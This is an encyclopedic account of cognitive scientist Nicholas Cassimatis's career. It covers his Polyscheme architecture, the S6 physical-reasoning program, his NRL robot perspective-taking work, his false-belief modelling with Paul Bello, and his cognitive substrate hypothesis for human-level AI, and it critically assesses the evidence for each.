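# Nicholas Cassimatis: His Career from MIT and Polyscheme to Rensselaer and Industry

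## Doctoral work at MIT and the design of Polyscheme

Nicholas Louis Cassimatis (born 1971) is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who studies human-level AI, meaning computer systems that can handle the same situations as a person equally well. His main work is Polyscheme, a program design that applies several very different reasoning methods together to one problem. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2002. By 2004 he and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory had a robot running on Polyscheme, and by 2006 he was working at the Human-Level Intelligence Laboratory of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State. In 2007 he, Paul Bello and Perrin Bignoli published a paper on how young children come to reason about false beliefs in the proceedings of ICCM, a cognitive modelling conference. In 2011 he founded SkyPhrase, which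 made software for interpreting ordinary sentences; Business Insider's *Yahoo Bought A Company That Lets You Talk To Computers* credits two of his students as co-founders. Yahoo bought the company, as Daily Research News Online's *Yahoo! Buys NLP Expert SkyPhrase* reported on 3 December 2013, and its team of four joined Yahoo's research unit in New York.

### The problem of combining methods

Polyscheme is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework of memory, reasoning and control on which researchers can build models of many mental tasks. The idea of a cognitive architecture took shape in the early 1980s, according to *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025). The term covers both a theory of how cognition is organised and the software that implements it. Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples. A researcher who models both arithmetic and sentence comprehension in one of these systems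 has to use the same memory and control for both, so the architecture is itself a claim about the mind.

By the time Cassimatis began his doctoral work, artificial intelligence had many methods, each with its own way of representing knowledge. Logical systems store statements and rules ("if p and q, then r") and derive new statements from them. Search programs try possibilities one after another and back up when they reach a dead end. A neural network passes numbers through layers of weighted connections. A Bayesian network, the standard tool for probabilistic reasoning, is a graph of variables whose probabilities change as evidence comes in.

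Cassimatis described the trade-offs among these methods in a later technical report, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Attention Manipulations on Operator Performance in C2 Task*. General search can handle almost any problem that a programmer can restate in its terms, but it takes too much time or memory on large problems. Reactive systems, which go almost straight from sensor reading to action, are quick but cannot make complicated plans. Scripts and stored cases, which are ready-made descriptions of familiar situations, are also quick but often fail when a situation differs even slightly from the one they describe.

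The methods are hard to combine in one program because they differin both data and control. To represent that a door is open, a rule system might use a symbol, a neural network a pattern of activation, and a Bayesian network a probability of 0.8. A rule fires when its conditions match, while a search works through a list of untried options. Stopping one method halfway so that it can use a result from another takes special code for each pair of methods.

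Understanding conversation involves tasks that constrain each other, which is a reason to stop a method halfway. For example, a listener's idea of what the speaker wants affects which words the listener hears. Yet programs of the period used different methods for these tasks. Speech recognisers often used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences; parsers used search; and programs that guessed a speaker's intention used logic, past cases or probability. Researchers usually either translated everything into one formalism, and so inherited its limits, or put each method in a separate module that sent messages to the rest. Cassimatis thought the modules were too loosely integrated. In a 2005 paper quoted in *Integration Without Integrated Models*, he called the lack of integration among cognitive models "a severe impediment" to a comprehensive model of human cognition.

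### The thesis and Marvin Minsky

The catalogue entry for the thesis, Cassimatis (2002), *Polyscheme*, places the doctorate in the Program in Media Arts and Sciences, part of MIT's School of Architecture and Planning, and gives the date as February 2002. It lists Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, under "Other Authors", and the thesis also appears on MIT Media Lab's *Marvin L. Minsky* page. Minsky is most likely listed because he supervised the thesis, though neither entry uses the word "supervisor".

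In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple, specialised processes with no single principle behind them. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), a study of that theory by Push Singh of the Media Lab, opens with a passage that attributes the brain's abilities to thousands of specialised subsystems produced by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The passage also describes different schemes that work together and exploit one another's abilities. This is close to Polyscheme's purpose, and in 2006 Cassimatis cited Minsky's book when he argued that a successful system would have to combine the benefits of every class of AI method. Cassimatis added a specific proposal for how the parts should exchange results.

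### Specialists and the focus of attention

In *Polyscheme*, Cassimatis started from three principles. The first is that different aspects of a situation call for different ways of representing knowledge and drawing inferences. Polyscheme therefore has specialists, which are modules that each model one aspect of the world with their own data structures and algorithms. A specialist for time can keep a graph of which intervals come before which, and a specialist for recognising objects can be a neural network. The second principle is that specialists must exchange information frequently, so that each one works from the most complete and accurate information available. They do this by all working on the same thing at once, called the focus of attention. The third principle is that the system needs a mechanism for choosing where to focus, because some facts matter more than others and the order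 in which it considers them also matters.

In his thesis, Cassimatis called that mechanism "attraction". Specialists use it to specify which foci they prefer, and the reflective specialist plays a particularly large part in steering the focus. He used the term "focus scheme" for a pattern of steering that carries out a known inference method, and described focus schemes for several methods, including backtracking search, script matching and counterfactual reasoning.

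His later technical report describes the cycle step by step, but with a simpler mechanism in place of attraction, a queue of propositions to be attended to. Each proposition has the form P(x, t, w), which means that relation P holds of x during the time interval t in the world w, which may be real or imagined. Its truth value is true, false or unknown. On each cycle the program takes the next proposition from the queue and collects a truth value for it from every specialist. It then passes all of those values to all of the specialists, which store them and draw whatever inferences they can. Finally, each specialist may add, delete or reorder propositions in the queue.

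Cassimatis worked through a small example. A perception specialist detects that A and C are true. A rule specialist holds the rule that A implies B. A neural-network specialist classifies any situation containing both B and C as an instance of D. The perception specialist starts by putting A and C on the queue. When A comes up, perception supplies the value "true", the rule specialist derives B, and B goes on the queue. When B comes up, the rule specialist supplies its value and the neural network stores it, but nothing new follows. Then C comes up, perception confirms it, and the network, which now has both B and C, produces D. D joins the queue, and the other specialists receive it only when the system focuses on it.

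The example takes four cycles to make a two-step inference, and Cassimatis conceded that the process is "relatively cumbersome". Every specialist also has to wait for the slowest one to return its value before continuing. The benefit is that no specialist builds on a value that another has grounds to reject, and a proposition that one specialist introduces for its own inference reaches any other that can use it. In the example, the rule specialist has no representation of D, and the network has no representation of the rule.

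### The common functions

By 2005 Cassimatis was explaining the design through two principles beyond the three in his thesis abstract. His common function principle holds that many AI algorithms can run as sequences of the same few basic operations. His multiple implementation principle holds that many computational methods can carry out each operation. In 2006 he listed four common functions as a "current best guess" and showed how a neural network that recognises objects could perform all four.

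| Common function | What it does | How the neural-network specialist does it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward inference | Derives new beliefs from a given set of beliefs | The object's features set the input units; activation spreads to the output units, which stand for its category |
| Subgoaling | Finds propositions whose truth would imply or falsify the one in question | For a question about an object's category, it returns the propositions that stand for the input units |
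| Simulating alternate worlds | Represents a possible or counterfactual state and draws inferences within it | It sets the input units to features that the object does not really have, and computes the category that would follow |
| Identity matching | Finds other objects that might be the same object | It computes the object's category and returns every object that it has put in that category before |

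A rule system performs forward inference by matching the "if" part of its rules against known facts. A hierarchy of categories does it by moving from a category to the broader ones that contain it, so a dog is also a mammal and an animal. Seen from outside, the rule system, the hierarchy and the network are interchangeable. Identity matching shows why Polyscheme needs more than one specialist. The network can establish only that two sightings were both of, for example, a red ball. Specialists in space and time are needed to judge whether it was the same ball, because that depends on whether a ball could have travelled from the first place to the second in the time available.

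The list changed in the later report, where Cassimatis counted storing a truth value and returning one as separate common functions. A sceptic could also object that "forward inference", if it covers both rule matching and the spread of activation in a network, means little more than turning inputs into outputs. This objection has some merit. The principles are more convincing as a specification from which programmers can learn exactly what a new module must be able to do than as a discovery about algorithms.

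### Algorithms as sequences of attention

If every specialist can perform the common functions, an algorithm becomes a policy for choosing what to focus on next. In backtracking search, for example, when the truth of A is uncertain, the system represents a world in which A is true and performs forward inference there, then does the same for a world in which A is false, and repeats the procedure for whatever is still uncertain. Stochastic simulation, a common way to estimate probabilities, follows the same steps but simulates the more likely worlds more often. After many runs, the estimated probability of a proposition is the fraction of simulated worlds in which it is true.

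On this account, such methods differ in how they respond to a gap in knowledge. Search explores each alternative, simulation favours the probable ones, and case-based reasoning retrieves the solution to a similar past problem and adapts it. Cassimatis named this the cognitive self-regulation principle in the later report and acknowledged that it resembles Soar, which responds to an impasse by reasoning in a separate problem space.

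When two algorithms each consist of a sequence of attention steps, a single sequence can carry out both. Cassimatis illustrated this in 2006 with an imagined task of eleven steps, each focused on one proposition. Six of the steps fire production rules ("if–then" rules) and eight update a Bayesian network, so some steps do both.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
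| Rule firing | ● | | ● | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| Probabilistic propagation | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |

Six and eight make fourteen, so three steps are shared (3, 6 and 7). Suppose that at step 3 the rule matcher establishes a fact that is also a variable in the Bayesian network. The network can use the value immediately, in steps 4 and 5, when the rule matcher is only a third of the way through its work. By the time the matcher resumes at step 6, the probabilities have changed, and it can use the new ones.

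In a conventional modular program, the rule matcher would run all six of its steps inside its own module before sending out the answer. A probability that would have changed its course at the second step would arrive too late, or the whole run would have to start again. The difference is greatest when one of the specialists handles a sensor. A search inside a module keeps exploring a route through a door that has just closed. In Polyscheme, each step of the search is a focus that the camera's specialist shares, so the new fact can enter at the next step if the system focuses on it. This advantage depends on choosing the right focus, a problem the eleven-step case doesn't address because Cassimatis stipulated a good order.

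The later report describes a more concrete hybrid. WalkSAT is a search method that randomly assigns true or false to every proposition and then flips one value at a time until all the constraints hold. Cassimatis paired it with a specialist that stores past cases. When the current situation is similar enough to an old one, the case specialist in effect flips several values at once, which may bring the search much closer to a solution. If the old case does not fit exactly, WalkSAT repairs the mismatch by flipping more values. A perception specialist can be added without changing either method. Whenever a sensor reading changes, the perception specialist moves the affected proposition to the front of the queue.

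Other designs combine methods by picking the best representation for each step and recording the result in a common working memory. *An architectural framework for complex cognition*, a later paper on Polyscheme, argues that this leaves the original problem unsolved, because something still has to choose the representation. It proposes maintaining several representations at every step, which makes integration harder but the system more flexible.

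*Xapagy* (2011) presents a system for reasoning about stories that uses a single representation and a single method of reasoning, and describes this difference from Polyscheme as apparently irreconcilable. But the paper grants that many of Polyscheme's specialists would need counterparts outside Xapagy's reasoning method if Xapagy had to work in the same domains. It also credits Polyscheme with a rigorous way of marking a state as past, hypothetical, distant or invisible.

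### S6, a program for physical common sense

Cassimatis tested the design in the thesis with a program named S6, which reasons about everyday physical events. S6 receives a two-dimensional projection of a simple physical world, where objects can pass out of sight behind one another. It keeps track of which object is which, infers events that it cannot observe, predicts outcomes, explains why something did or did not happen, and revises its conclusions when new information arrives. It has specialised techniques for identity, time, events, causality, space and paths. It combines methods that are normally used separately, with representations that include scripts, logical propositions, neural networks and constraint graphs.

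S6 received problems as propositions, in a notation that Cassimatis adapted for later work. In the later version, the rule that an unsupported object falls is roughly this: if object o is at place p1 during interval t1, and place p2 is below p1 and empty during t1, then o moves from p1 to p2 in an interval that begins exactly when t1 ends. In a small example he published in 2006, an object resting on a shelf falls to the floor. Objects at rest do not leave shelves by themselves, so something must have pushed it, in an event p that nobody saw. Claw marks found later on the shelf imply another event, w, in which a cat walked there. If w took place near where the object had been, p and w may be the same event, which Cassimatis wrote as Same(p, w). To infer this, a program has to reason about cause, place and the identity of events, and revisit an earlier conclusion when new evidence appears.

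Cassimatis took his test material from developmental psychology, where researchers show infants short physical events to find out what they expect of the world. In one well-known experiment, which Baillargeon describes, Leslie and Keeble (1987) showed six-month-olds one of two films. In the first, a red brick moved up to a green brick and touched it, and the green brick moved off immediately. The second film put a half-second delay between the two motions. The experiment tested whether infants treat only the first event as causal. Scenes like these suit a program such as S6 because they are visually simple and getting them right depends on the knowledge of time, contact and cause that its specialists hold.

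Cassimatis reported in the thesis abstract that S6 "successfully reasons about many scenarios" from infant research. This is good evidence for the limited claim that specialists with incompatible data structures can share one focus of attention and reach sensible conclusions about the physical world, which was the engineering point in dispute. It is much weaker evidence about infants. "Many" does not specify a success rate, and Cassimatis knew the right answers before he built the program. Because its input was propositional, S6 also did not have to identify objects in an image, which is a large part of what an infant does. Even when a program reaches the same conclusion as a child, it may do so by an entirely different process.

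Medical Xpress (2011) reported on a later MIT model, from Josh Tenenbaum's group, that matched infants' expectations about physical events quantitatively, the first to do so with such precision. The group's explanation was that infants mentally simulate possible scenarios and work out which outcome is most likely, an idea that clearly resembles Polyscheme's alternate worlds. Quantitative predictions allow a closer test than a list of scenarios handled correctly, because the size of any error can be measured. Tenenbaum still thought infants were "much smarter, in a sense" than the model, and planned to add principles such as gravity and friction.

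Cassimatis argued that S6's methods are part of a common-sense substrate underlying much of human thought, and that the system's success therefore showed Polyscheme's importance for intelligent systems "in any domain of human cognition". S6's scenarios varied, but they all involved physical reasoning, so his argument needed evidence from a very different domain. He chose grammar, and in 2004 he reported a parser that used the same mechanisms to work out the structure of sentences.

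## Robots and models of other minds: work with Greg Trafton and Paul Bello

Cassimatis also worked on robots in these years, at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, DC. He was there by August 2002, six months after the date on his thesis. That month, in *A Task Domain for Combining and Evaluating Robotics and Cognitive Modeling Techniques*, he, Trafton and colleagues proposed hide and seek as a test for integrated systems. Papers from 2005 still list him at NRL, without a job title, and by 2006 he had moved to RPI.

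His main collaborators were Greg Trafton, Alan Schultz and Magdalena Bugajska, all researchers at NRL's Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence. Trafton also studied human memory, and Schultz had developed navigation methods for mobile robots. *Communicating and Collaborating with Robotic Agents* (2005), a chapter Cassimatis wrote with the group, describes their aim as building robots that think and act like people, whether or not the robots look human.

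### Reasoning and reacting in one robot

In *Integrating Cognition, Perception and Action through Mental Simulation in Robots* (2004), Cassimatis, Trafton, Bugajska and Schultz tried to use Polyscheme to make robots that could both plan ahead and react to changes. A robot that plans its whole route before moving can work out a long one, but the plan goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chair. A reactive robot swerves around the chair but may never find the way to the next room.

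They built three programs as sequences of attention. The first was a motion planner that used search. The second was a truth maintenance system, which keeps track of which beliefs depend on others. The 2002 paper shows why a robot needs one. A block falls behind a screen that hides a table, and an observer assumes that it landed on the table. The observer then learns that there are two tables with a gap between them, and concludes that the block must have fallen through to the floor. The observer must also give up anything else inferred from the block being on the table. The third simulated the physical world, which let the robot predict what objects would do while it couldn't see them.

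The specialist connected to the robot's video camera contributed to every step of these programs. Another puzzle in the 2002 paper shows how the senses can rule out possibilities during a search. A light ball falls behind a screen, into either a bucket of water or a bucket of hot coals. The reasoner first supposes that the ball fell on the coals. If it were rubber, there would be a smell of burning rubber, so the reasoner checks for that smell and finds none. If it were plastic, there would be a different smell, and the reasoner checks for that and finds none. It concludes that the ball must be in the water.

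He, in *Report #4*, a University of Maryland course report, traces an example from the 2004 paper in which the robot has to decide whether an object that reappears is the one it saw before:

1. The robot watches a second robot move left and disappear behind a wall.
2. A robot that looks the same appears at the left end of the wall. The object-recognition specialist finds that the two match, and the identity specialist proposes that they are the same robot.
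3. The causal-rule specialist finds this plausible. If nothing stood in its way, the second robot would have come out about there.
4. The observing robot drives closer and sees another wall behind the first one, across the path that the second robot would have taken.
5. The difference specialist detects the conflict with the assumption that the path was clear. The system goes back, changes that truth value and rejects the identity. There must be two robots.

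Timing matters too. In a similar puzzle from 2002, the robot that comes out from behind a screen can't be the one that went in if a barrier was already there, but a barrier that someone adds after the robot has come out is no reason to doubt that it is the same robot.

The 2004 robot is evidence that new camera data can overturn a conclusion in the middle of a chain of reasoning. In 2006 Cassimatis made the stronger claim that the robot was as robust as a purely reactive one, because each focus was quick and closely tied to the environment. Whether that is true depends on the speed of the slowest specialist. The work was an engineering demonstration and does not establish whether people keep track of hidden objects this way.

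### What the speaker can see

The group's next project involved Robonaut, a humanoid robot NASA was developing to assist astronauts. The NRL team wanted astronauts to be able to talk to it as they would to each other. Schultz (2007) describes in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* how the team studied tapes of two astronauts and a ground controller during underwater training for a space station assembly task. In about 4,000 utterances, the astronauts changed their frame of reference roughly every other utterance. About 25 percent of the time, they had to take someone else's perspective or make someone else take theirs. In one instruction, the ground controller described a handrail as "by your right hand", which depends on where the listener is, and "straight nadir", which means towards the Earth.

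*Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005) presents Polyscheme as an architecture for taking another person's perspective and describes a complete working system. A companion paper from the same year, *Collaborating with Humanoid Robots in Space* by Sofge, Bugajska and colleagues, describes a case in which a robot and a woman face each other in a room with two cones. The robot can see both, but something hides cone 1 from her. She says, "Robot, go to the cone." The request is ambiguous to the robot because "the cone" implies that there is only one.

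Polyscheme resolves the ambiguity with an attention rule. When a person acts, it simulates the world at that moment from that person's perspective. Speaking counts as an action, so the request triggers a simulation. The person can't see cone 1, so the simulated world contains only cone 2, and "the cone" must mean cone 2. The simulation is separate from the robot's own beliefs, so the robot still knows about cone 1.

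The team demonstrated this on Robonaut with two wrenches and a plastic container that hid one of them from a person. When the person said "Give me the wrench", speech-recognition software turned the sound into text, an NRL parser called Nautilus interpreted it, and Polyscheme chose the wrench the person could see. Robonaut looked at it and pointed to it. If Polyscheme could not choose an object, the robot was to tell the person so.

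However, the team gave Robonaut a list of the objects and their positions instead of having it find the wrenches by sight, and was still working on visual recognition and grasping. The demonstration therefore tested whether Robonaut could identify which object a person meant in a known scene, but not whether it could work out from a camera image what that person could see.

It is weaker still as evidence about human thought, because the group solved the cone problem with two different models. The second used ACT-R/S, a version of the ACT-R architecture with added spatial memory, and ran only in simulation. It uses a series of rules to inspect the speaker's viewpoint. Since both models pick the right cone by quite different mechanisms, their success cannot show which mechanism people use. Deciding between them would take measurements on which they differ, such as how long people need as the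 scene gets more complicated.

There is better evidence that people like robots to behave this way. *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005) reports two studies of what people want from a robot that finds their request ambiguous. They preferred it either to take their perspective and act on it or to ask what they meant. A robot that asks needs no model of the speaker's view, though the speaker then has to say another sentence. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) went further and gave human subjects the same mindreading tasks as their robot to compare the two. The NRL group continued to work on mental simulation after Cassimatis left. In *Incorporating Mental Simulation for a More Effective Robotic Teammate*, Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2008) applied it to a robot and a human who have to occupy two guard stations quickly after an alarm.

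### Hide and seek

The 2002 paper had recommended hide and seek because the game makes it difficult for a researcher to avoid the hard parts. A player has to see, move without hitting things, remember where it has looked, revise its guesses and think about what the other player knows. Cassimatis co-authored the study that followed, but its model ran on ACT-R, not Polyscheme.

In *Children and robots learning to play hide and seek* (2006), Trafton, Schultz and colleagues asked how children under four can seem to play the game quite well when they are poor at working out what others can see. They studied one child, E, a coauthor's daughter, who played fifteen games at three and a half. In the first she went into another room and closed her eyes. In the second she was out in the open, and the seeker told her that she might not want to hide there. Then she hid under a piano. She hid under or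 inside something (often just a room) in twelve of the fifteen games, and in the last one she chose a glass coffee table. She correctly named the left and right hands of a person facing her less than half the time. Two years later she made no mistakes about left and right, and in seven of ten games she hid behind an object, sometimes moving to keep it between herself and the seeker.

The team concluded that the younger E had learned which objects and relations make good hiding places, without considering what the seeker would see. Their model learned in the same way, starting with little more than the ability to close its eyes. It used the advice about not hiding in the open and found reasonable places within four games. Like E, it would hide under clear glass. The team also ran the model on a wheeled robot, which "closed its eyes" by turning its back, recognised furniture by coloured markers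 and improved from spoken feedback. They then had the robot seek by looking where it would have hidden, and it found the person.

Unlike the Robonaut demonstration, this study has a record of human behaviour, including mistakes, to compare with the model's. The match is loose, however. Left alone, the model learned faster or slower than E did, and it reproduced her sequence of hiding places only "with some guiding". Trafton and his colleagues warned against generalising from one child in her own house. The seeking robot found a person by using its own habits as a guide, which shows how far a player can get without a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or can see.

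### False beliefs as alternate worlds

Cassimatis took up theory of mind with Paul Bello of the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York. In *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition* (2006), Bello and Cassimatis modelled the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In Bello and Cassimatis's version, a child and another person, Susan, both know that there is a cookie in jar 1. Susan leaves, and someone moves the cookie to jar 2. When Susan comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Susan will look. Most children begin to answer "jar 1" between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Younger children tend to say "jar 2", where the cookie is.

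Polyscheme could already represent hypothetical worlds. Bello and Cassimatis added a relation called MindOf, which links a person to a world that represents how things are in that person's mind. Susan's world starts as a copy of the real one, except that whatever is certain in reality is only likely in the copy, so the two worlds can differ when there is a reason. To keep the program simple, they had Susan wear a blindfold instead of leaving the room.

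| Time | What happens | Real world | Susan's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Susan and the model both know where the cookie is | Jar 1 | Jar 1 |
| t2 to t5 | Susan is blindfolded; at t4 the model sees the cookie in its new place | Jar 2 | Jar 1 |
| t6 | The blindfold is off and Susan wants the cookie | Jar 2 | Jar 1 |

Normally the model's sighting at t4 would carry over into Susan's world and put the cookie in jar 2 there as well. One rule prevents this by blocking the step from perception to knowledge in a person's world at any time when that person can't perceive locations. Another rule assumes that things stay where they were, so at t6 the cookie in Susan's world is still in jar 1. Finally, an action rule predicts that people search for what they want where it is in their own world, so the model's answer is "jar 1".

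To model three-year-olds, Bello and Cassimatis removed MindOf and used a cruder action rule, which predicts that a person will search in a place if the object is really there and the person saw that place earlier. They ran this rule on a task that Wellman and Bartsch published in 1988, in which Susan has seen a marker pen on the kitchen table but not the one on a shelf in the living room. Children too young to pass the standard task can say that she will go to the table. The rule gives this answer in one step, so the children could succeed without any idea of belief. Applied to the cookie task, with both jars in view at the start, the rule would predict a search in jar 2, which is the mistake three-year-olds typically make.

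On this account, the change at about age four is small. A child has to acquire one rule about perception, modify the rule about action, and start using alternate worlds for other people's minds. Bello and Cassimatis cited separate evidence that young children can already reason about imaginary situations. They also argued that a child can pass the task without a concept of belief, because Susan's world contains an ordinary cookie in a different place and no object representing a belief about it.

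A running program supports that last claim well, since one working example is enough to show that something is possible. A critic could still reply that a world tied to Susan by MindOf is a representation of her beliefs under another name. The claim about development needs more than an example, but Bello and Cassimatis collected no new data from children and built the model to give answers that psychologists already knew.

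Alan Leslie explains the same shift differently. He holds that three-year-olds already understand belief but cannot yet suppress the tempting answer, and that they improve as their inhibitory control grows. According to *Can Changes in Inhibitory Control Explain Child-Level Theory of Mind Development?*, a 2019 computer model by Wang, Hemmer and Leslie reproduced the age differences through changes in inhibitory control, though only for groups of children and not for individuals. If an experimenter makes the tempting answer easier to resist while keeping Susan's mistake the same, Leslie's theory predicts that many more three-year-olds will succeed. In Bello and Cassimatis's model, they should still fail unless the change also lets a simpler rule produce the right answer.

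That exception is a weakness because someone can usually write a simpler rule for an early success after the fact, as Bello and Cassimatis did for the marker pens, and the number of early successes has grown. The review *Theory of Mind* describes experiments without verbal answers that suggest similar abilities in infants as young as nine months. Berthiaume, Shultz and Onishi (2013) also think a single change at four is too simple. Their paper *A constructivist connectionist model of transitions on false-belief tasks* uses a neural network to model two separate transitions in preschoolers. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) likewise argue that children develop an understanding of belief in steps, rather than being born with it or gaining it all at once at four or five.

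Researchers have not settled on any of these accounts. The review found that each has trouble explaining some of the data, and that their predictions are often too ambiguous for an experiment to refute. Bello and Cassimatis had made much the same complaint in 2006 and thought that precise programs would help. Their own program specifies a mechanism precisely but doesn't predict error rates or response times that an experimenter could check. In 2008 they and Pat Langley published a paper on how to judge such models.

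## The Rensselaer laboratory and the case for human-level AI research

By the time he and Bello were modelling false beliefs, Cassimatis had left the Navy for RPI in Troy, New York, probably in 2005 or early 2006. In the summer of 2006 he was an assistant professor of cognitive science there and was developing Polyscheme at the Human-Level Intelligence Laboratory. Before his doctorate he had studied mathematics at MIT and psychology at Stanford, but according to a profile on MacSurfer, he began working on AI and language at fifteen. He wrote a program that translated French into English, which helped to put him on USA Today's list of the top twenty high-school students.

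At RPI, Cassimatis asked how far the methods of S6, his program for physical common sense, could be applied beyond physics. He answered in a 2006 article in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 27, No. 2). The article appeared in a special issue on human-level intelligence that he edited with Patrick Winston of MIT and Erik Mueller, who had built a large database of common-sense knowledge.

### The profusion problem

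Cassimatis thought human-level AI looked so difficult because it seemed to need too much of everything. He called this the profusion problem. Knowledge is one part of it, since even a program that answers questions about football fixtures may need facts about almost any subject, and the largest hand-built collections, such as Cyc, did not come close to holding them all.

The other part concerns procedures. Cassimatis's example was again spoken conversation, which needs a different method at each stage, from recognising words to planning a reply. Conversation is only one human ability, and the work of connecting methods grows faster than the number of methods. If programmers have to write special code for every pair, ten methods need 45 connections and twenty need 190.

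Cassimatis doubted that the learning methods of the time could solve this problem by letting computers learn the knowledge and algorithms for themselves, because most of these methods worked within one formalism. A method that adjusts the connections in a neural network, for instance, can only produce another neural network. Other techniques learned which of several existing algorithms to use but did not invent new ones. His argument assumes that no single formalism is enough for human-level intelligence, which a supporter of neural networks would dispute.

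### The cognitive substrate hypothesis

His own solution starts from the fact that people can reason well about aeroplanes, parliaments and stock markets, although the human brain reached its present form before any of these existed. People must therefore think about them with mechanisms that evolved for older purposes, such as handling physical objects and getting on with one another. The cognitive substrate hypothesis, a strong version of this idea, holds that once a machine can solve a certain, relatively small set of problems as well as people do, adapting it to achieve the rest of human-level intelligence will be comparatively simple. Cassimatis's first guess at the set was reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires.

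The evolutionary argument is good evidence that people reuse old mechanisms, but it does not show that there are few of them or that adapting them is the easy part. Minsky thought the mind had a great many mechanisms, and people had modern brains for a very long time before anyone did algebra.

Cassimatis also drew on linguistics. Ray Jackendoff had shown that a few concepts from the physical world can represent the meanings of many sentences that aren't about physical movement. "John entered the room" describes John going along a path that ends in the room. In Jackendoff's notation, "John became drunk" has the same structure, except that the path ends in a state. When John receives $100, the money goes along a path of possession that ends with John. A class that lasts until nine o'clock goes along a path in time that ends at nine.

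However, two sentences can share a structure without supporting the same inferences. If a ball goes from Ann to Bob, Ann no longer has it, but if a piece of news goes from Ann to Bob, she still has it. Cassimatis was aware of the general difficulty. In the 1970s Roger Schank had proposed a modest set of primitives for representing the meaning of language, but his programme had not led to human-level AI. Cassimatis attributed this to the lack of a program that could reason as well as a person about the notions the primitives relied on, such as cause and space, rather than to the primitives themselves.

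His psychological evidence came from experiments on how people picture abstract ideas. In 2001 Daniel Richardson and colleagues found that people consistently matched the verb "push" with a horizontal image and "respect" with a vertical one, perhaps because they imagine looking up to someone they respect. In a second study in 2003, people had to work harder to understand sentences with verbs like "respect" while they looked at a horizontal arrangement of objects. Neuroscientists had also repeatedly found activity in the brain's visual and motor regions during thought that involved no perception. These results show that spatial imagery accompanies some abstract thought and can interfere with it, but not whether anyone needs spatial mechanisms to work out, for example, which of two colleagues a manager respects more.

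Cassimatis did not need the hypothesis to hold in every domain. If a substrate covered most of them, researchers would still have a smaller problem, could build systems for new domains more quickly, and could connect those systems easily because they shared the substrate. The practical question was whether a program built for one domain could be useful in a very different one.

### A sentence as a physical event

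His main demonstration was the parser he had presented in 2004, which used the mechanisms of his physical-reasoning model to find the grammatical structure of sentences. Cassimatis pointed out that speaking a sentence is an event made up of smaller events, in which the speaker utters each word. Several notions from grammar therefore have physical counterparts, even though grammarians discuss noun phrases and binding principles rather than the forces and collisions of physical theories.

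| In grammar | In physical reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | The order of events in time | "John bit the dog" and "The dog bit John" differ in the way that loading a gun before pulling the trigger differs from doing so afterwards |
| Word class | A category of event | A common noun is a kind of noun, as running is a kind of motion |
| Phrase | An event with smaller events as parts | "The dog" consists of uttering "the" and then "dog" |
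| What a pronoun refers to | Whether two objects are the same | In "The dog chased the cat through the park where it lives", "it" may be the dog, the cat or something else |
| What a phrase modifies | Whether two events are the same | "John saw the man with the telescope" |

The last sentence is ambiguous because either John or the man may have the telescope. The parser treats "with the telescope" as an event, and grammar requires that this phrase modify something else in the sentence. The program therefore infers another event, the utterance of whatever the phrase modifies. Cassimatis called this event pp-head. The program infers that pp-head must exist before it identifies which utterance it is. The man has the telescope if Same("the man", pp-head) is true, and John has it if Same("John", pp-head) is true.

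Cassimatis's example of the object that fell off a shelf works the same way, with the unseen push replacing pp-head. Most grammarians would attach the phrase to "saw" rather than to "John" when John is the one using the telescope. Cassimatis's general rule allows a phrase to modify a verb, so this correction would change one of the candidates but not the method.

The parser treats silent parts of a sentence similarly. In "The dog John bought bit him", the dog is what John bought, but no object follows "bought". Many linguists say there is a gap there. Cassimatis represented the gap as an utterance that nobody hears and identified it with the phrase about the dog, which is also the subject of "bit".

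Cassimatis reported that once he had found these parallels, the parser took very little extra work and no new algorithms. This reuse shows that one set of mechanisms can represent both falling objects and relative clauses. The program's value as a parser is harder to judge. The 2006 article does not report its accuracy on a body of text, so it cannot be compared with other parsers of the time. It received sentences as propositions about events instead of as sound or ordinary text. For the telescope sentence, the article lists the two candidates but does not show how the program would choose between them, which is the hard part of understanding such a sentence. In principle, Polyscheme could use a camera during parsing to check who was holding a telescope.

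It is also unclear what carried over from physics. The parallels depend on time, categories, parts and identity, but not on space, force or support, which distinguish physical reasoning from other kinds. Almost any organised activity has an order, parts and categories, so a sceptic could say that the parser succeeded because its notation was very general. A harder test would be a domain that needed the rest of the list, such as negotiation, where beliefs, desires and uncertainty matter.

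Cassimatis's research programme had three stages: build a substrate, find ways to map other domains onto it, and automate the mapping. He worked out the mapping for grammar himself and left the automation for later, assuming that existing research on analogy would supply much of it. A great deal depends on that assumption, because if a skilled researcher must discover how each new domain resembles physics, the programme will have replaced the need for many algorithms with a need for many mappings.

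### Reviving the original goal

Cassimatis was also trying to persuade other researchers to work on human-level intelligence. In October 2004 he and Winston chaired a three-day symposium on the subject in Arlington, Virginia, one of eight that AAAI, the main American association for AI, held there that weekend. The page *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004* in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists fourteen papers. Kenneth Forbus and Thomas Hinrichs described "companion" systems as a step towards human-level AI, William Swartout and colleagues wrote about virtual humans, and Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski argued for "psychometric AI", which gives programs intelligence tests designed for people.

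Five of the seven articles in the 2006 special issue developed work from the symposium. Cassimatis and Pat Langley, who studied cognitive architectures, each wrote one of the other two.

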